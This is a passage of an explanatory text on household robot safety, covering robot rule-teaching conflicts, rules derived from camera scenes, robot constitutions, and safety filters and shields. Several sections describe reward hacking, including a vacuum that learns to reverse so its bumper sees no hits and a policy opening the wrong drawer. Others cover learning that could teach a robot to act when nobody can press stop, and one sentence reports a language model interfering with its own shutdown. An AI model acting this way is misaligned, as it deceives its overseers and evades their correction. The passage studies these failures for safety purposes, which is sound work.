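The Robot House's teaching system, TeachMe, compares rules automatically. Saunders, Syrdal and colleagues designed it so that older people, carers and relatives could teach the robot (*Teach Me–Show Me*, 2016). Users choose what the robot should do and when, and the system writes the rule. Non-technical users can't set a rule's priority, and every rule they add gets the same one. To give the tray rule a different priority, its owner would have needed the version for technical users.

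Equal priorities keep newly taught rules from outranking each other, but they lead to ties. In Dixon's example, an owner asks for two reminders at 2 p.m., one for a favourite television programme and one to take medicine. The robot runs whichever rule its database happens to return first, so the medicine reminder may never run.

Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, added a check for such conflicts. Their Behaviour Checker compares the conditions and priorities of each new rule with those of the existing ones. If all of one rule's conditions also appear in another rule, the first "overrides" the second when it has a higher priority and "interferes" with it when their priorities are equal. The check takes less than a second. The screen then shows the two rules and the conditions they share, and the user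 can fix the conflict or ignore it, though this leaves open who should be allowed to ignore it.

Koay and colleagues tried this with 20 people aged 26 to 69, who played newly hired technicians setting up the robot for a fictional older woman. The rules they were given to teach it contained hidden conflicts. For example, when the kettle was on, the robot was supposed to go to the kitchen with its tray raised under one rule, but ask "Are you making tea?" and go to the sofa under another. Each participant taught some rules with the checker on and some with it off, when they had to work out why the robot wasn't doing what they had taught it.

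The researchers concluded that the warnings helped people understand the problem, and they found no significant effect of technical background. But with 20 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The participants also tested each rule right after teaching it, whereas a real owner might add a conflicting rule months later, after forgetting the first.

The check is fast because it ignores a lot, including whether a rule can be interrupted. It would catch the tray rule at priority 85, since "the fridge door is open" is also a condition of the fridge warning. At priority 50, ignoring interruption would make it report the conflict backwards, with the fridge rule possibly displacing the tray rule. In fact, the tray rule can't be interrupted, so it usually blocks the fridge warning.

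The checker also misses conflicts between rules with unrelated conditions. An uninterruptible rule to stay beside anyone on the sofa until they get up could block the medicine reminder all evening, even though the two rules share no condition. The checker also doesn't assess whether an action is dangerous, so it would flag a rule for bringing hot soup to a toddler's bed only if that rule's conditions overlapped with another's.

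Full model checking could find the sofa conflict, and a tool like the one from Gainer and colleagues could rebuild the model after each change. Koay and colleagues decided against it because counterexamples are hard to explain to users. It can also demand a lot of memory. Webster and colleagues needed about 10 gigabytes per check on a laptop with 16, and expected that adding rules would exhaust it. Each new yes-or-no condition can double the number of states, so ten of them could turn the 130,593 states in the later model into about 134 million. (NuSMV doesn't have to list states one by one, so the time may grow more slowly than that.)

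A maker could use both methods, running the quick comparison as soon as the owner saves a rule and the full check overnight on its own computers, before the rule takes effect. Owners wouldn't have to write formulas, because the maker could supply a general requirement that every warning the robot could give before the change is still possible afterwards. If the check fails, the robot could skip the counterexample and tell the owner that with the new rule it will never warn her about the fridge.

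## Rules that depend on context and history

A maker can check overnight that an owner's new rule leaves the old ones working, but that check can't show that any of the rules suits what is on the kitchen table the next morning. A robot can carry an empty cup over an open laptop with little risk, but if it makes the same movement with a full cup, a splash can ruin the laptop.

There are too many cases like this one to write a rule such as "keep full cups away from electronics" for each. Suppose a robot can carry 100 kinds of object past 100 others, in any of a dozen positions such as above, under or around. That makes 120,000 combinations to allow or forbid, and the right choice can also depend on whether a sponge is wet or a stove is on.

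Writing rules about properties instead of individual kinds of object considerably reduces the number of rules needed. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) describes a catalogue of 262 kinds of household objects and fixtures, tagged with properties such as "raw", "fragile" and "microwavable". One rule about raw food then covers every kind of uncooked meat. But a catalogue can only record what is generally true of cups, not whether a particular cup is full, because that depends on how it has been used that day.

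Newer systems therefore derive rules from the scene in front of the robot. Tests of one such system, CORE, directly measured what a ready-made list misses. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) ran 60 simulated trials for each method in a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. In half of the trials, the navigation program was steering the robot somewhere it shouldn't go, such as through a line of traffic cones. In the other half, the route was fine and the safety system was not supposed to intervene.

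| Where the rules came from | Safe trips completed | Unsafe trips prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |
| A language model, before the robot saw the place | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| CORE, from the robot's camera view | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| The researchers, who supplied the correct rules | 100% | 96.6% |

The language model that wrote rules in advance had the same instructions as CORE but no view of the place. It produced general rules, such as avoiding hazard signs, which helped only where the hazard was obvious.

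### From a camera image to a limit on motion

The example of the laptop and the cup comes from *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for robot arms. The system first combines 50 to 200 images from a depth camera into a three-dimensional map of the table and labels the objects in it.

The system then gives a language model (GPT-4o) the names of the object in the gripper and one object on the table. It asks about one position at a time, for example whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above a laptop. It repeats each question and takes the majority answer. It also asks whether the arm should be cautious near the laptop and whether the arm may rotate the cup.

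Each answer becomes a limit on motion. To keep the cup from passing above the laptop, the program stretches the laptop's outline upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth shape around the resulting column. It then defines a number h that is positive when the gripper is outside the column and zero at its surface. The gripper may move only in ways that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) falls to zero as h does. Far from the column, the gripper can approach quickly. At the surface, it can't go any further in. In one scene the researchers used α(h) = h² for normal movement and h²/4 for cautious movement, so from the same place a cautious arm could approach only a quarter as fast.

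The last step is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. It runs 45 times a second and picks the joint speeds closest to the operator's command that stay within all the limits.

Brunke and colleagues tried this on a real arm with eight combinations of scene and load, each with five movements under remote control. With a dry sponge near some books, a filter that only avoided collisions was enough. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the collision filter let the arm break the rules 42 percent of the time. Their own filter had no violations in any of the 40 movements. However, they counted violations against the rules that the language model had produced, so this result is evidence that the filter enforces its rules, but not that the rules were right.

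### Where the steps break

The first step can fail because a camera doesn't capture what matters. In the laptop trials, the language model received the words "cup of water", which already indicated that the cup was full. A robot could work that out by weighing the cup when lifting it, but the weight doesn't reveal the temperature. Tsai and colleagues point out that a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one, and they propose testing robots on the same hand-over with a cold, a warm and a dangerously hot glass. A robot with only ordinary cameras would probably treat all three alike.

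Even visible dangers are harder for AI models to recognise in video than in written descriptions. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested three leading models of the time on scenarios based on hospital injury reports. From written descriptions, the models picked the most likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average. Their accuracy was lower on videos, with a gap of 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent for GPT-5. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but it matters for a home robot because the robot has to recognise dangers from what its cameras show.

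In another of their tests, the models had to apply a stated limit to a picture, for instance by pointing out which objects a robot with a 20 kg lifting limit could pick up. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 percent of responses included something that broke the limit. The smaller, faster models that could run on board a robot generally did worse across these tests.

The model can then choose too many rules. Brunke and colleagues checked their questioning method against more than 50 correct rules. It found 99 percent of them, but only 60 percent of the rules it produced were correct. If a scene called for six rules, the method would produce about ten, four of them unnecessary. Erring towards too many rules is sensible. However, the researchers had adjusted their questions until the results on this set were good enough, so the method may do worse on new scenes.

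The next step, working out where a rule applies, caused most of the problems in CORE's trials on a real robot. CORE expresses its rules with four operators: on, near, around and between. For a wet-floor sign it uses "around", which enlarges the sign's outline in the image and forbids the enlarged area. For a row of cones it forbids the space between them. It projects these areas onto a floor grid of 20 cm squares and treats a square as safe if at least half of the observations there were safe.

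Ravichandran and colleagues ran CORE on a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. They repeated six tasks five times each, and 26 of the 30 trials succeeded. One failure came from an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, CORE misidentified something or put a boundary in the wrong place. The controller never crossed a boundary that CORE had drawn correctly, so a better controller wouldn't have prevented any of the failures. Six tasks in one laboratory are too few to predict a failure rate for homes.

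Rules can also come too late for the robot to follow them. CORE's model took an average of 4.1 seconds to interpret an image on a server-grade graphics card. A robot walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 5.7 metres in that time, which is longer than many kitchens. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds, but it chose correctly for only 75 percent of the test images, compared with 88 percent for the larger model. In two of the 60 simulated trials, the model recognised the hazard too late to keep the robot out.

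Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that CORE should keep at least 90 percent of trips safe. The calculation assumes a safe radius of 4 m around the robot at the start, that CORE recognises each forbidden area before the robot enters it, and that no update suddenly makes the robot's current position unsafe. The last assumption is reasonable for traffic cones, but when a toddler walks up to a robot carrying soup, the robot's position becomes unsafe even though the robot hasn't moved.

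### Rulebooks that a model writes

Another approach keeps a general rulebook and leaves its interpretation to a model. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a rulebook a constitution. To write one, they start with an ordinary photograph from a robot's camera. A model proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edits the photograph to show it. The model then writes instructions that would be good or bad in the new scene, and a rule against the bad ones. Another program merges thousands of such rules into one document.

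The system applies the constitution by asking a model whether an instruction violates it. The researchers compared the answers with human judgements on their ASIMOV benchmark, where guessing would score about 50 percent. With no constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched the human judgements 83.6 percent of the time. The constitution that scored best overall, which has 128 rules and is as long as a short novel, raised this to 87.7 percent. A two-line constitution raised it to 88.8 percent.

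The long rulebook earned its place in a different test, in which the researchers instructed the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. Agreement was then 33.6 percent with no constitution, 61.3 percent with the short one and 80.9 percent with the long one. Detailed rules seem to help most when the model's own judgement has failed. (The comparisons with no constitution are a little unfair, because the model then had to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction was desirable.)

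Sermanet and colleagues also tried to repair rules automatically, using a model to generate situations in which a rule gives a bad result and then amend the rule to cover them. For example, "a robot may not injure a human being" would forbid life-saving surgery, so the amended version refers to minimising harm. Five rounds of this raised the average score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 percent, but ten rounds lowered the score of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics from 75.1 to 67.7 percent. An amendment that fixes one case can evidently worsen the results in others, so a maker would have to retest the whole rulebook after each change.

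In a live video demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item. The rule about fragile items was sensible and the model had recognised the banana, but it applied the rule without accounting for its purpose. The researchers conclude that a perfect constitution can't exist and that interpreting rules requires common sense. Their benchmark tests judgements about instructions, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a robot will carry out an approved instruction safely.

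### A lamp cord around a pitcher

Tsai and colleagues (October 2026) argue that improving each step separately won't be enough, because the robot can cause harm even when every component works as designed. They therefore apply the two tests introduced earlier to the whole interaction: whether the active rule is still the right one (protection validity) and whether the robot can still satisfy it (protection viability).

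Their main example is a robot that has to move a desk lamp. The lamp's cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. A robot told to keep its arm clear of the pitcher can obey that rule and still drag the pitcher onto the floor by the cord. The rule fails the first test because it covers contact with the arm but leaves out the cord.

A robot that corrects a rule late can run out of time to obey it. Suppose the robot notices the cord only after lifting the lamp. It adopts the right rule, which is not to pull the cord, but it may no longer have an easy way to follow it. Carrying on would pull the pitcher over, and stopping abruptly would leave the cord taut, so the robot has to lower the lamp slowly. That works only if the pitcher hasn't started to tip.

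Better recognition alone wouldn't give CORE the right rule here, because none of its four operators can express that one object is attached to another. Even a robot that represents the cord may predict its effect wrongly. To find out which step failed, Tsai and colleagues suggest a paired experiment in which the lamp, pitcher and request stay the same and only the cord's path changes. The experimenter would record whether the robot's rule changes with the cord's path and whether the pitcher moves. If the robot can't see where the cord goes, Tsai and colleagues recommend that it look from another side or ask.

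Tsai and colleagues report no new trials, and the lamp and the other household scenes in their paper are thought experiments. The results from CORE fit their argument, but the paper offers no evidence that their remedies would work.

### A cloth with paint on it

Some rules depend on past events that are no longer evident from the current scene. In another thought experiment from Tsai and colleagues, a robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth. Someone interrupts the robot while it is rinsing the cloth, and it leaves the cloth folded. Later, a person asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth looks clean, and the task record may list it as cleaned, but there could still be paint in the folds.

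Remembering the rule "don't reuse a dirty cloth" is the easier part, and software could do it reliably by 2023. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) translated English rules into temporal logic and had experts check the translations. A monitoring program then tracked past events and rejected any action that would break a rule. It also sent an explanation of the problem to the language model planning the task, so that the model could revise its plan.

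They tested it on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each, such as closing the fridge after opening it. GPT-4 did the planning.

| How the planner dealt with the rules | Tasks completed | Runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| It received no rules | 94% | 30% |
| It read the rules in its instructions | 100% | 56% |
| The monitor enforced them, with unchecked translations | 88% | 94% |
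| The monitor enforced them, after experts had checked the translations | 98% | 100% |

On a Spot robot with up to ten rules, the monitor again prevented every violation, while GPT-4 with the rules only in its instructions stayed safe in 34 percent of runs. With more than five rules, GPT-4 had no safe runs. Today's models would probably follow a longer list, but an independent monitor has the advantage of not depending on the planner's recall of the rules. The third row of the table is more realistic for a home, because few users know temporal logic.

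The monitor's perfect score depends on complete and accurate information. The simulator supplied the true position and condition of every object. In the Spot trials, the researchers gave the system access to object states and assumed no mechanical failures. If the records list the painted cloth as clean, the monitor will allow the robot to wipe the chair with it.

Huang and colleagues make a similar assumption in SafeManip, which tests whether robots follow rules like these during the movements themselves. One of its ten rule templates forbids anything that has touched raw food from touching clean things until it is sanitised. Others require a robot to hold an object steadily until releasing it, or forbid it from putting anything into a microwave that already contains something.

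SafeManip applied the rules to seven robot models, on 50 simulated kitchen tasks and 40 simulated tabletop tasks. It counted violations per opportunity, since a robot that seldom picks anything up has few chances to drop something. Models that completed more tasks weren't necessarily safer, and a robot could break a rule during a run that counted as a success, as it would if it served a salad from a bowl that had touched raw chicken. SafeManip takes the contamination from the simulator's records, but a robot in a real kitchen can't directly sense whether a spoon has touched chicken, so it has to record the contact and infer what the spoon touched next.

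Robots are beginning to have memories that could support such rules. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes SafeMem, which stores objects as points in a network and their relationships as links. In its example, a robot about to water a plant has a power strip in its memory, so it first moves the plant away from the strip. According to Tsai and colleagues, SafeMem keeps objects in memory after they leave the camera's view, and its developers also tested it on a real robot arm.

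*MessyMem* (2026) describes a memory that also records outcomes: after the robot handles something, a vision-language model examines images of the interaction and adds the result and any newly revealed contents. This suits the cloth example better, because "the robot began rinsing" and "the paint is gone" become separate entries. But an image of a folded dark cloth isn't enough to tell whether the paint is gone, and someone could swap two similar cloths while the robot is in another room.

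Tsai and colleagues propose attaching each restriction to a particular object and specifying what evidence would lift it. The cloth would stay off limits until the robot had unfolded and inspected it, or an authorised person had confirmed that it was clean. Neither changing tasks nor a record that the robot had started to rinse would lift the restriction. In terms of their two tests, the right rule stays active, and the robot can easily satisfy it by washing the cloth again or taking another one.

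### What caution costs

A robot that lifts restrictions only on good evidence will keep some for too long. Suppose the owner washes the painted cloth while the robot is charging. The robot has no evidence of this, so it still refuses to use the cloth. After a few months in a busy family, it could have a long list of cloths, spoons and chopping boards that it won't use.

Unknown relationships have the same effect. If a robot picks up 40 things a day, can't see in 10 percent of cases whether something is attached, and refuses whenever it is unsure, it will refuse four times a day. If something is attached in one in 100 of those cases, the robot will prevent one accident every 25 days, and the other 99 refusals in that time will be unnecessary. The owner then has much the same reason to loosen the robot's rules as the vacuum owners had to cover their cliff sensors. If the robot offers only one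 setting, the owner will probably loosen the rules for hot drinks as well as lamps.

If the robot moves its camera for a second look, and this correctly settles nine out of ten unclear cases, refusals and questions fall to about three a week while the robot still prevents the same accidents. Each look might take a few seconds. A robot that never moved would get the best score on a benchmark that counted only accidents, so it is useful to measure how robots resolve uncertainty as well. Google DeepMind (2026) has introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that covers this.

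Caution is also less inconvenient when it adjusts a movement instead of forbidding a task. In a small comparison by Brunke and colleagues, people who moved bottles with a remotely controlled arm completed 132 transfers an hour and broke no rules with the safety filter on, compared with 120 an hour and violations 5 percent of the time with it off. If a needless rule sends a cup around a laptop, the owner waits an extra second or so, and few people would bother to switch that rule off. If a needless rule forbids carrying cups near the desk, the owner has to fetch the drink themselves.

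A robot that is still unsure should be more cautious when a mistake could do more harm. If the worst outcome is washable paint on a chair, it can reasonably ask once and accept the owner's answer. If a toddler is reaching for a mug and the robot can't tell whether the mug is hot, it should keep the mug out of reach, even though most of the mugs it withholds will be cold.

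## Trial-and-error learning, with and without a safety filter

If a robot can learn from experience which actions turn out well, nobody has to write a rule for every hazard, such as a hot mug. In reinforcement learning, the usual form of trial-and-error learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and adjusts its policy to make actions with high rewards more likely. Makers can do this in simulation, where a fall does no damage, as Fauna did when it trained Sprout with simulated disturbances. The learning can also continue on a real robot, or on the maker's computers between updates.

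Safety then depends on what earns points. A designer who wants a gentle robot has to turn gentleness into something that the robot or a simulator can measure, and that measure can be misspecified, just as an interlock can. A bumper with a blind spot fails only when something is in it, but a learning program tries thousands of variations, and if exploiting the blind spot earns points, the program can end up doing so every time.

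### A vacuum that learns to reverse

Suppose a maker wants a vacuum to cover the floor quickly without hitting the furniture. The vacuum earns 10 points for each minute of driving forwards and 8 for each minute in reverse, which is a little slower. It loses 2 points for each bump that its bumper switch detects, and the only bumper is at the front.

| Per minute | Forwards | In reverse |
|---|---|---|
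| Points for driving | 10 | 8 |
| Actual bumps | 6 | 6 |
| Detected bumps | 6 | 0 |
| Points lost | 12 | 0 |
| Total | −2 | 8 |

Reversing earns 10 points a minute more, so the vacuum learns to reverse, and it hits the furniture as often as before. Careful forward driving could earn even more, up to 10 points with no bumps. But it beats reversing only if the vacuum has less than one bump a minute, which takes a lot of practice to achieve, while turning round takes almost none.

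Someone who connected a neural network to a Roomba reported a very similar result. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors, and the robot "learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back." The anecdote includes no data or description of the training. It comes from *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list that the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna compiled from several older collections.

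Such behaviour is called reward exploitation, reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The idea predates the robots, and *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum that ejects dust so that it can collect it again. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore disables its vision.

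Adding a measurement to fix one problem may create another. A rear bumper would fix the reversing vacuum. An accelerometer would be more general, because it registers a jolt from any direction, but the robot would then receive a smaller penalty for hitting a cat than for hitting a table leg, because the softer impact produces a weaker jolt.

*Inverse Reward Design* proposes a different remedy, in which the robot treats its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The designer chose the reward with certain situations in mind, so outside them the robot should allow that the designer may have wanted something else. A vacuum whose designer considered only forward driving would have reason to distrust the 8 points it gets in reverse.

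### When a camera image decides the reward

Scoring a chore such as "open the middle drawer" is harder than counting bumps, so developers increasingly use a visual reward model, a neural network that takes the instruction and images of an attempt and outputs a score. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed how a robot can exploit such a model while every ordinary check looks fine.

Their robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before the trial-and-error training, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2 percent of simulated attempts and the wrong one in 14.1 percent. Training with a reward model called Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. For comparison, the researchers trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. Successes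 then rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table.

| Reward used in training | Opened the requested drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
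| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The two checks a developer would normally make both looked good. The success rate rose during training, and Robometer, the reward model, scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. But when the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, it did so only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Only about one failure in six was of that kind, so the overall figure stayed high.

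The training increases wrong-drawer failures even if they score slightly less than successes. In theory, training that penalises the policy for moving too far from where it started changes the share of each outcome like this:

new share ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger training. Here is the effect with invented scores, close to the real starting shares, and β = 0.5:

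| Outcome | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.80 | 17% | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.75 | 14% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.20 | 69% | 41% |

Most failures at the start are fumbles that move nothing and score badly. Opening any drawer scores higher, so both kinds of drawer-opening become more common as fumbles become rarer. Luo and colleagues proposed a general rule that an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. Because the rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, developers can apply it before training. On a second task, stacking a particular cube, the researchers predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two.

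Their fix is to rescore each attempt using the corrected images in the drawer table, in which every object that the instruction doesn't mention is back where it started. An attempt that opened the upper drawer then looks as if nothing had happened, so it gets a low score. Redrawing a scene like this is easy in a simulator, which stores every object's position. In a real kitchen, the robot would first need an accurate model of the scene.

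The wrong drawer in the study was harmless, but in a home it might contain knives. A maker who looked only at the success rate would release the Robometer policy as an improvement.

### Learning from interruptions

A robot that is still learning can treat interruptions by owners and interlocks as part of the task. Suppose a vacuum in the hallway can earn 6 points by staying there or 10 by cleaning the living room. On half of its living-room visits, a parent presses stop because the toddler is on the floor, and the vacuum earns nothing. The learning method determines whether the vacuum keeps visiting the living room.

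Two classic methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. After each step, they move the estimate towards the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next, and they differ in how they work out that value:

- Q-learning uses the best action available next, whether or not the robot takes it.
- Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next, including a forced stop.

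Q-learning therefore values the living room at 10 points, so the vacuum keeps going there. Sarsa averages the 10 and the 0 to get 5, which is less than the hallway's 6, so the vacuum avoids the living room even when the toddler is at nursery. This bias is only a nuisance here, but it would be more worrying if it taught a robot to do its riskier chores when nobody is near the stop button.

Orseau and Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that interruptions do not affect Q-learning in the long run, provided the robot keeps exploring and the interruptions leave it enough chances to do so. Sarsa is affected, but a small modification fixes this by using the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had interrupted it.

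The proof covers interruptions that override the robot's choice of action. If the parent instead carries the vacuum back to its charger, the program records a living room from which robots sometimes vanish, and even Q-learning will mark the room down. Many newer policies also come from methods such as PPO, which Luo and colleagues used for the drawers. PPO learns from the actions the robot actually takes, as Sarsa does, so developers can't assume that it shares Q-learning's immunity. (In one test, a language model that controlled a robot interfered with its own shutdown, a problem that this proof doesn't address.)

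A maker can't tell from the robot's reward whether interruptions have biased its behaviour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes safe interruptibility in a set of small test environments, each with a second score, hidden from the learning program, that measures the behaviour the designers intended. A maker could run a similar check in simulation by training a vacuum with and without interruptions and comparing what it does afterwards.

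### How a safety filter limits speed

Since a reward can't guarantee safe behaviour, designers often put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The one that kept a cup away from a laptop limits how quickly h, the margin to danger, may shrink. The simplest version of that limit is

dh/dt ≥ −a·h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and a is a constant that the designer chooses. If h is the distance to a person and a is 2 per second, then at 70 cm the margin may shrink by at most 1.4 metres per second, the same as NEO's listed walking speed. The limit falls to 0.7 metres per second at 35 cm and 0.2 at 10 cm. A robot that starts 70 cm away and always approaches at the limit is 9.5 cm away after one second and 1.3 cm away after two, and in theory it never reaches the person.

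The limit applies to how fast the gap closes, so the person's movement counts too. If a toddler walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot may approach at 0.4 metres per second at most when they are 0.7 metres apart. At 0.5 metres it must stand still, and any closer it must back away.

Engineers call a function like h a control barrier function. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two other common types of filter. A predictive filter simulates the next few moments and checks that the robot could still reach safety. A reachability filter works out in advance the largest set of situations from which the robot can always stay safe, and keeps the robot within that set.

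All of them rely on a prediction of how the robot will respond to a command, and a heavier load can make that prediction wrong. To follow the limit above, the robot has to decelerate at its speed multiplied by *a*, which is 2.8 metres per second squared when it starts slowing from 1.4 metres per second. Suppose a 20 kg wheeled robot can brake with a force of 60 newtons, and its owner then has it push a laundry trolley.

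| Load | Strongest braking | Distance needed to stop from 1.4 m/s | What happens 0.7 m from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 m/s² | 0.33 m | The robot keeps to the limit |
| 10 kg trolley | 2.0 m/s² | 0.49 m | It breaks the limit briefly but stops in time |
| 30 kg trolley | 1.2 m/s² | 0.82 m | It hits the person at about 0.5 m/s |

The filter runs exactly as it did in the maker's tests and approves 1.4 metres per second at 0.7 m in all three cases. With the heavy trolley, that approval is worthless, because the robot can no longer slow down as the formula requires. (The table also leaves out the trolley's length, which would make matters worse if the distance sensor is on the robot.)

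Lowering a to 0.85 would solve the problem. The robot would then start slowing 1.65 m from the person and need to brake at just under 1.2 m/s², which it can do even with the full trolley. But the filter would need the new mass, which could be estimated, for example, from the force it takes to get the trolley moving. Using the lower value all the time would be simpler, but the robot would then move slowly through every room with someone in it.

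A filter also can't respond to hazards that its sensors don't detect. If the reversing vacuum's filter used only front distance sensors, it would let the vacuum reverse at full speed.

### Shields for separate choices

A safety filter for choices between a few separate actions, such as turning left, turning right or waiting, is called a shield. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two points at which a shield can act. It can remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards with a safe one, such as braking.

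The shield calculates the probability that an action will lead to harm within a certain number of steps, assuming the robot acts as safely as possible from then on, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Say a robot with a full tray reaches a junction in the hallway. Turning left carries a 1 percent risk of a collision, turning right 4 percent and waiting 0.5 percent. With a threshold of 2 percent, the shield blocks only the right turn. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield in Pranger and Könighofer's software permits the least risky one, so the robot always has an action available, but that action may still be dangerous.

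The threshold can also be relative to the lowest risk available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter that allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a number δ, is no greater than that minimum. With δ at 0.5, the robot at the junction may take up to twice the minimum risk, so it can still turn left. With δ at 1, only the lowest-risk action is allowed, so the robot has to wait.

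These percentages come from a model of the robot's surroundings, and Jansen and colleagues point out that the validity of the results depends only on the quality of that model. They tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on simulated warehouse robots, and modelled how the other characters and vehicles move by first watching them in smaller settings. Toddlers are harder to model than forklifts, and the way a toddler moves changes while the robot is in the house, for example as the child learns to run. Pranger and Könighofer have automated most of the work other than building the model, which someone still has to do for any setting beyond their ready-made practice environments.

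### Does a policy learn caution behind a filter?

Developers often leave the filter on while the policy learns. This prevents accidents during training, but it also means the policy has no accidents to learn from. Suppose two robot vacuum policies are trained behind a filter near a staircase. One steers away from the stairs, while the other drives straight at them and the filter turns the robot round each time. If both clean the same area of floor, they receive the same reward, so training does not favour the first, even though the second would send the robot down the stairs if the filter stopped working.

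*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of shielding in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent, and it loses if it crashes. The researchers trained policies with and without a shield against crashes. In the harder of the two main set-ups, which rewarded risky attacks on the other snake, each policy then played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without.

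| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that only blocks moves | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield that also deducts points for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield that also deducts points for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

All four policies did about equally well with the shield on. Without it, the policies that had trained behind a shield did clearly worse than the one that had learned from its own crashes. According to the researchers, this is because a blocked move never earns a bad reward, so the learning program can treat it as a harmless alternative.

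Deducting 100 points for each blocked move narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these deductions are harder to learn from because they punish a move that might lead to a crash some steps later, whereas an unshielded snake is punished when it crashes. They conclude that a policy trained with a shield also needs the shield when it is deployed.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) reported a more encouraging result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They used six small grid worlds in which the program can't see everything, such as a maze of hidden traps or a room with a faster robot to evade. They removed the shield from some policies suddenly after 1,000 practice episodes, and from others gradually, by lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of safety violations over 5,000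 episodes, averaged across the six worlds.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

Here, a policy that once had a shield was safer than one that had never had one, even after the shield was suddenly switched off. In Snake, the policy that had never had a shield was safer.

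Part of the reason is that programs learn better without a shield in Snake than in the grid worlds. A program playing Snake can learn a lot from crashing, since crashes are frequent and their cause is visible. In the grid worlds, rewards are rare. A program making random moves in the trap maze crashes after about 12 steps on average, but with a shield it survives and reaches the exit after about 47. Without a shield, it may seldom reach the exit at all. In another grid world, the unshielded policy learned to hide in a corner and never went for the goal. The shielded policies in the grid worlds were therefore compared with much weaker unshielded policies than those in Snake.

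The policies also differed in whether they kept learning after losing the shield. Könighofer and colleagues tested theirs with the shield off but trained them no further. Carr and colleagues continued training, and the policies that suddenly lost their shield made 1,867 mistakes over thousands more episodes. Their 502 later violations reflect this unprotected practice as well as what they had learned with the shield on. Switching the shield off gradually worked much better, probably because the policy experienced the consequences of unsafe actions a few at a time, when it was already good at the task.

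In a home, each of the 27 violations could be a fall down the stairs or a scald, though they do no harm in a grid world. A maker who wants this benefit should do the gradual switch-off in simulation. Even then, the policy won't be as safe as one that keeps its shield, which had no violations. That record depends on the shield's model including every change that can happen in the world. The model for Carr and colleagues' shield doesn't need the probability of each change, which makes it easier to build, but a home has many more possible changes than a grid.

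### A proof that filtering need not cost performance

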